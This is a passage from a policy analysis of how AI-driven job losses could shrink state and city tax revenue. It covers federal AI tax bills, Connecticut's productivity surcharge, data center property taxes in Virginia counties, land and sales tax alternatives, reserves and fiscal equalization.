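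Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion. The bill would pay out 5% of the fund each year, or roughly $1,000 per American at first. This would share the gains from AI more directly than any of the other proposals, but it would do little to slow job losses, since a company that has given up half its shares saves just as much by replacing a clerk.

Supporters of these bills think the corporate income tax covers too little of the AI industry. Muresianu responds that it already applies to AI profits. But Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on revenue or tokens, like a digital services tax, would collect money from them even when they have no profits.

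None of the three bills has passed, and any that haven't when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A token tax in another country would fall largely on American companies and could provoke tariff threats, as digital services taxes have. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt the tax together, as the European Union did with its AI and privacy laws.

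### Setting a rate before anyone knows the effect

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* objects that nobody can yet tell how far AI will replace workers and how far it will make them more productive. The paper argues that cigarette taxes make sense because governments want people to smoke less, but that less use of AI would mean fewer medical advances and slower growth. It recommends keeping the tax system flexible and, if labor income does shrink, considering broader consumption taxes or changes to the corporate tax.

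Casar's bill partly addresses this, since its rate is low while unemployment is low. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports it, said of the industry's job-loss predictions, "If they're wrong, this proposed tax will raise little revenue." But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax would go up while companies were already struggling, even if AI had caused no job losses.

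In a paper summarized in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell center their argument on the uncertainty over whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly make them more productive. They extended a standard model of automation and tested policies in both cases. A tax designed for the first case caused large losses in the second, and a policy designed for the second did badly in the first.

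Under one proposal, the government would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidize it when they rise. Congress would first remove the gap between taxes on labor and capital, then create a national sales tax on AI use. An independent body would adjust the rate according to wages or the unemployment that AI causes. Of the policies compared, only this one improved welfare in both scenarios.

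The rule's main weakness is that the independent body would have to determine regularly whether AI has affected hiring at all, a question economists have disagreed about for the past two years. Billions of dollars would depend on the answer. The body would also use national figures, so if pay rose across the country while a city of call centers lost its main employers, companies would get a subsidy for the software that had replaced the city's workers.

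### What would reach states and cities

None of the bills would give states or cities money to spend as they choose, though Congress has provided such money before. From 1972 to 1986, the general revenue sharing program sent federal money to local governments with few conditions, and the 2021 pandemic relief law gave states, localities and tribes $350 billion.

Casar's bill comes closest. All the revenue from its tax would go to a trust fund, and states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits could compete for grants to create jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure. The money would have to pay for hiring, so a city couldn't use it to cover a fall in its wage tax, but the city would collect some tax from the new workers. If a grant paid for 100 local jobs at $50,000 each, the state and city in the earlier example would collect about $405,000 a year.

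The fund would start small. Each $100 billion of taxable AI revenue would bring in $3 billion at the starting rate, enough to pay for about 43,000 jobs at $70,000 each. Grants would go to the places that wrote the best applications, which might not be the ones that had lost the most jobs.

Kelly's fund would help state budgets for a few months at a time. It would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a person's former pay for 26 weeks, so someone who had earned $60,000 a year would get $22,500. A state that taxes benefits at 5% would collect $1,125 of that, compared with $1,500 from the same person's wages, though California and Pennsylvania don't tax unemployment benefits. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, includes statements from the mayors of Phoenix and Tucson, who praise the act's support for workers but don't mention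 city budgets.

Sanders's plan could cost some states money. A state that counted the $1,000 payment as income and taxed it at 5% would collect $50 from each resident who owed tax. But California earns a great deal from taxing residents' gains on AI company shares, and it couldn't tax gains on the half of the shares that the federal government owned. States where few people hold those shares would have much less to lose.

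## What could a state or city do on its own?

None of the bills in Congress would directly replace lost tax revenue, so states and cities may have to replace it themselves. They can choose from many taxes, but whatever a state taxes heavily can move to a neighboring state much more easily than it can leave the country.

### Why a state can't simply copy a national tax

George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski modeled this problem in 1986, and John Wilson published a similar model the same year. In these models, many small places share a fixed national stock of capital, such as buildings and machines, and each taxes the capital within its borders to pay for public services. Owners move their capital until it earns the same after tax everywhere. If one place raises its tax, capital leaves until what remains earns enough to cover the increase. The owners lose almost nothing. Residents pay instead,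 through lower land values and lower wages, since workers with less equipment produce less.

In the model, each extra dollar of revenue costs residents 1 ÷ (1 − e) dollars, where e is the percentage by which local capital shrinks when the tax rises by 1%. That is $1.25 if e is 0.2 and $2 if e is 0.5. For a whole country with a fixed stock of capital, e is zero and the cost is $1. Each place counts departing capital as a loss even though another place gains it, so they all keep the tax lower than they would if they acted together.

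Physical capital is harder to move. Legal Theory Blog's *Imparato, Avi-Yonah & Sam on Data Centers* (2026) summarizes an argument that AI ties more of companies' value to infrastructure that can't move. But servers wear out within a few years, and an operator can respond to a new tax by installing the replacements elsewhere.

High earners can move too, though most don't. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that after California raised taxes on top incomes by up to 3 percentage points in 2012, an extra 0.8% of the affected taxpayers left the next year. The state still gained revenue, but those departures, together with lower reported income among people who stayed, cost it about 45% of what it would have gained if no one had responded to the increase.

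A state can reduce the problem by taxing AI companies' sales to customers in the state instead of the computing done there. Suppose an AI company has $1 billion in annual sales, 3% of them in one state, and spends $150 million a year on computing there. A 5% tax on computing would raise $7.5 million a year, but only until the company moved the work to a state without the tax. A 5% tax on sales to the state's customers would raise $1.5 million a year wherever the servers were.

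Even a national tax on data centers could drive investment away. Tax Foundation analysts quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* warned that two Senate proposals might push it overseas.

### Which AI taxes are open to states and cities

Ramzanali sorts 34 possible taxes on AI into six groups. At least three would have to be federal: a tariff or export fee on chips, the removal of federal tax breaks from data centers, and an expansion of the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service. The Constitution bars states from taxing imports or exports without Congress's consent. States could adopt some version of most of the other taxes. Cities have fewer options because they have only the taxing powers that their states give them.

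| Group | Taxes listed | Examples open to a state | Examples open to a city or county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 10 | Sales tax on equipment; taxes on electricity, emissions or gross receipts | Property tax; water and facility fees |
| Chips | 2 | Tax on computer equipment | The same, where state law taxes business equipment |
| Data | 3 | Taxes on data brokers or on holding personal data | Few; Chicago's social media tax comes close |
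| AI companies and products | 10 | Taxes on tokens, AI revenue, advertising or digital goods | Robotaxi and digital goods taxes, with state permission |
| Automation | 4 | Robot tax; layoff tax; surcharge for displaced workers | Few, mostly through an existing business tax |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Higher taxes on profits, capital gains or wealth | Few; New York City taxes both profits and personal income |

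Some of these taxes could violate the Internet Tax Freedom Act or the Commerce Clause, the two federal limits at issue in the case over Maryland's advertising tax.

Congress could restrict state taxes on AI much further. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that covered taxes and fees imposed specifically on AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national framework that would broadly override state AI laws, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*. An executive order can't cancel a state tax, so a ban would have to come from Congress. An ordinary sales tax that includes AI would be safer from such a ban than a tax on AI alone.

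States could also stop their cities from taxing AI. ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has written one stating that local governments shall not enact "discriminatory taxes" on AI, according to Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias*. The draft calls this the "sense of this State", which might not bind a city, but a legislature can pass a binding ban, as Florida has done for autonomous vehicles.

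### Connecticut's productivity surcharge

Connecticut has gone furthest toward taxing automation itself. Senate Bill 515, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Connecticut Workforce and a Productivity Gap Surcharge* (2026), required the state's budget office to design an annual charge on employers with a "productivity gap". The bill defined this as a rise in revenue per employee hour when a company "materially" cuts its Connecticut payroll while its gross revenue holds steady or grows.

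Suppose an insurer has $100 million in revenue and 500 staff who each work 2,000 hours a year, so it earns $100 per hour worked. If it replaces 100 clerks who were paid $80,000 each and its revenue stays the same, it earns $125 per hour. The bill set no rate for the surcharge but tied it to the employer's earlier productivity and its reduced payroll. If the clerks had paid 5% state income tax, a 5% surcharge on the $8 million of saved pay would raise the $400,000 the state lost. The general budget would still be short, because the bill reserved the money for retraining and technical education.

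The test could miss a firm that has to pass its savings on to customers, because lower prices reduce its gross revenue. Like other taxes on job cuts, it would also miss a new company that never employed the clerks. But a company that moved an office to Massachusetts could owe the surcharge even if it had automated nothing.

The bill also included a permanent state tax exemption for extra revenue that an employer earned by using technology alongside a "stable workforce". To qualify, a company had to keep its Connecticut headcount and payroll at or above 95% of their three-year averages. Those averages fall as the company shrinks, so a company that cut its headcount as far as the rule allowed every year could lose about 24% of its staff in ten years and still qualify, as long as raises kept its payroll above the limit.

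The exemption could be expensive. If a qualifying company's revenue rose from $100 million to $120 million and it made a 10% profit on the increase, exempting that $2 million profit from Connecticut's 7.5% corporate tax would cost the state $150,000 a year.

At the public hearing, Francis Pickering of West COG, a regional council of local governments, asked how the state could reliably attribute a productivity gain to displaced workers, and how it would treat remote work and companies that operate in several states. The state's main business lobby, CBIA, argued that the surcharge would discourage efficiency and make Connecticut less competitive. If legislators failed to pass the plan by July 2027, the bill would have had the budget office put it into effect itself. The office said this might have unconstitutionally handed over the legislature's power to tax, according to the Connecticut General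 Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026).

The finance committee approved the bill 34–20, but it stalled in the Senate. Its language then reappeared in the state's budget bill, according to CBIA's *'Productivity Tax' Resurfaces in Budget Bill* (2026). The Senate passed the budget bill 30–6 and the House passed it 127–31, according to CBIA's *State Budget Adjustments Hike Spending, Skirt Guardrails* (2026), and Governor Ned Lamont signed it.

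The budget version requires the office to submit a plan, including a surcharge formula, by January 1, 2027. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 1* (2026) describes no power for the office to impose the surcharge on its own, so nobody will owe it unless legislators vote for it. The fiscal note on the original bill estimated that a consultant would cost up to $300,000 to write the plan, but did not estimate how much a surcharge would raise.

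Mississippi considered a tax of up to $10,000 for each job that a larger employer eliminated because of AI, and New York considered a similar one, but neither got far, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. A state that taxes income at 5% collects $2,500 a year on a $50,000 job, so $10,000 would cover four years of the lost tax. A New Jersey bill would instead give up to $750,000 in tax credits to employers that adopt AI and keep their headcount. That would cost the state money even when the employer had no plans to cut anyone.

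### Data centers as a local tax base

Data centers are the part of the AI industry that a county can most easily tax, because they stand on its land and contain very expensive equipment. Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has the best-known cluster. Its data centers supply 45% of local tax revenue in fiscal 2027 and 69% of the year's increase, according to the *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026) by the Loudoun Coalition, a local group. *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025) reports that they occupied less than 3% of the county's land in 2025.

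Most of the tax revenue from data centers depends on the servers. Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes land and buildings at $0.805 per $100 of value and data center equipment at $4.15. The tax on a $1 billion building would be about $8 million a year. If the county valued $1 billion of new servers at half their cost, the tax on them would be about $21 million in the first year. If it valued them at a tenth of their cost by the fifth year, the tax would fall to about $4 million, so the county needs operators to keep replacing their equipment to sustain the revenue.

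Neighboring Prince William County collected $293.7 million from data centers in tax year 2024, 77% more than the year before, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Taxes on computer equipment made up $123.9 million of that. The county then raised its equipment rate from $3.70 to $4.15, the same as Loudoun's, and expected the increase to bring in another $18 million, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). Operators have less reason to move between neighboring counties that charge the same rate.

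States have mostly competed to give data centers tax breaks. Hong (2026), in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*, counted 36 states that offer them. Virginia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2010. Officials expected the exemption to cost about $1.54 million a year, but it cost roughly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* from the Loudoun County Democratic Committee, which wants to repeal it.

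Virginia would not necessarily gain $1.6 billion by doing so. Its legislative audit commission estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the qualifying investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. That share is probably lower now because sites with enough electricity have become scarce.

Michel (2026), in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies*, argues that a generally available exemption for business purchases merely makes the tax system more neutral. The Tax Foundation makes the same argument about software. The argument is weaker for an exemption that only some buyers can get, such as Virginia's, which requires a minimum investment and a certain number of jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative*.

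Some states are withdrawing their incentives, which could raise the cost of new data centers by 7% or more, according to *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026). Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for the electricity data centers use in July 2025. At the federal level, Senator Bernie Moreno's RECLAIM Act would put a 100% tax on state and local incentives for large AI data centers, according to the Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*. An exemption worth $10 million would then incur $10 million in federal tax, so states would have no reason to offer it. This could end the kind of tax competition Zodrow and Mieszkowski model, but it would take the choice away from the states.

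Many residents oppose data centers. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on them in 10 states in November 2026, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. A place that turns a data center away also gives up the property tax it would have paid.

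### The money stays near the servers

If a Hartford insurer replaces its clerks with an AI system that runs in Loudoun County, Virginia, Connecticut loses the income tax on their pay and Loudoun collects property tax on the servers. Buddy Rizer, Loudoun's economic development director, told the Washington Examiner that data centers save the average homeowner there about $3,800 a year. Prince William County cut its tax on cars in the same budget that raised its tax rate on equipment. Louisa County, also in Virginia, cut its personal property tax by 15%, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*.

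A state can share some of this money among its own communities. Virginia's school funding formula gives less state aid to places with valuable real estate, so some of the benefit of Loudoun's buildings reaches other school districts. But the formula doesn't count the value of servers.

A 1971 state law created a broader system in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Each community puts 40% of the growth in its commercial and industrial tax base into a regional pool, and communities with less property wealth per person get a larger share back. Such a pool would help a nearby city that lost its office jobs, but not one in another state.

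### Taxes that don't depend on AI

A state could replace revenue lost to AI without taxing AI by extending its sales tax to more services, such as haircuts, repairs and gym memberships. If taxable purchases make up 35% of people's spending, as in the earlier examples, raising that share to about 37% would replace the 1.9% of revenue that the average state would lose from a 5% fall in pay. The change is small, but service businesses fight it. Florida extended its sales tax to a wide range of services in 1987 and repealed the change within months. Sales taxes also take a larger share of income from low earners, because they spend more of what they earn.

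Cities rely more on property tax. To replace the $146 million that Philadelphia would lose in the earlier example, the city would have to raise its share of the real estate tax by about 15%. Owners would pay first, but landlords could pass some of the increase on to tenants. A higher rate also discourages building, whereas a tax on land alone would not, because the supply of land is fixed.

Suppose a parking lot and an office tower each occupy land worth $5 million, and the tower itself is worth $45 million. A 1% property tax collects $50,000 from the lot and $500,000 from the tower. To raise the same total from land alone, the city would need a rate of 5.5%, and each owner would pay $275,000, which would give the lot's owner a strong reason to build something.

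Land is a less secure tax base than it seems because its value depends partly on local jobs. A land tax would also collect very little from data centers, which in Loudoun occupy little land and owe much of their tax on equipment. Many state constitutions require the same tax rate on land and buildings, though Pennsylvania allows some cities to tax land at a higher rate.

Charging drivers by the mile would mainly replace the fuel tax that electric car drivers don't pay, not income tax. Oregon has run a voluntary program since 2015 that charges about 2 cents a mile, or about $240 a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. Such a charge, like the robotaxi mileage fees some cities have proposed, is hard to avoid without driving less. It costs rural drivers more, and many states are allowed to spend the money only on roads.

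| Option | Revenue | Who bears it | Can the tax base leave? | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax on more services | Large | Households, with low earners paying a larger share of income | Only if customers do | Usually the legislature |
| Higher property tax | Large | Owners and some tenants | New buildings and equipment can go elsewhere | Local government, often under state limits |
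| Land tax | Potentially large | Landowners | No, but its value can fall | Legislature, sometimes with a constitutional amendment |
| Charge per mile | About as much as the fuel tax it replaces | Drivers, especially rural ones | Only if people drive less | Legislature |
| Larger reserves | None; moves money between years | Current residents, who get less spending or higher taxes | No | Legislature or council |
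| National grants | Whatever the national government provides | Taxpayers nationwide | Harder than leaving a state | National legislature |

### Saving the windfall

Some states have extra money now because of the AI boom. Minnesota's November 2026 forecast projects a $5.7 billion balance for its 2028–29 budget period, and officials credit much of the stronger economy to AI investment (Marsden 2026, *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*). But $5 billion of that balance carries over from the current period, and the state expects spending to exceed revenue by $1.8 billion in 2030–31.

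Loudoun County created a reserve for its data center revenue in 2023, with a target of 10% of a year's collections. The reserve held $80 million through fiscal 2025, and the proposed 2026 budget would have added $47.7 million to reach the target, according to the Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. If data center revenue fell by a quarter, a 10% reserve would cover the loss for about five months, giving the county time to change its budget.

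Paying off debt suits a permanent loss better, because it lowers costs for decades. Connecticut expects to make more than $1 billion in additional pension payments in both fiscal 2026 and 2027, which should save about $200 million a year for 25 years, according to the governor's office's *Governor Lamont Signs FY 2027 State Budget* (2026). The state must save its most volatile revenue above a set threshold, but the same budget raised that threshold by $813.7 million for 2026, which freed that money for spending. Loudoun is using some of its data center taxes to pay for construction it would otherwise have borrowed for.

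### Sharing revenue between places

None of these measures helps much in a town that has lost most of its tax base. A higher level of government can help by collecting taxes across a wide area and giving more to places that can raise less on their own, which economists call fiscal equalization.

Suppose ten states of equal population each have a tax base of $50,000 per person and tax it at 10%. The national government pays any state whose base falls below the average 10% of the gap. If automation cuts one state's base to $45,000, that state loses $500 per person in revenue. The average falls to $49,500, so the state gets a grant of $450 per person and bears only $50 of the loss. If automation cuts every state's base by the same amount, no state gets a grant, because equalization only shares losses among states.

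Canada's constitution commits the national government to making equalization payments. Australia distributes the revenue from its national goods and services tax partly according to how much each state could raise itself, including from payroll tax. If New South Wales lost more of its taxable payroll than other states, it would get a larger share, but only after a delay, because the calculation uses several years of past data.

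The United States has no general equalization program. The revenue sharing that Congress ended in 1986 came closest, since its formula gave more to places with low incomes and high tax effort. A new program could add evidence of lost local pay to a similar formula. It would still need a national tax, and aid for a downturn in one part of the country would compete with other demands on the federal budget.

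A state first needs to know where its tax base is shrinking. Connecticut now requires its revenue department to publish each year how much of the state's income, sales and corporate tax comes from each town, with the first list due by October 31, 2026. The figures could show income tax from a town falling well before its property values do, but state grants to towns won't automatically rise in response.
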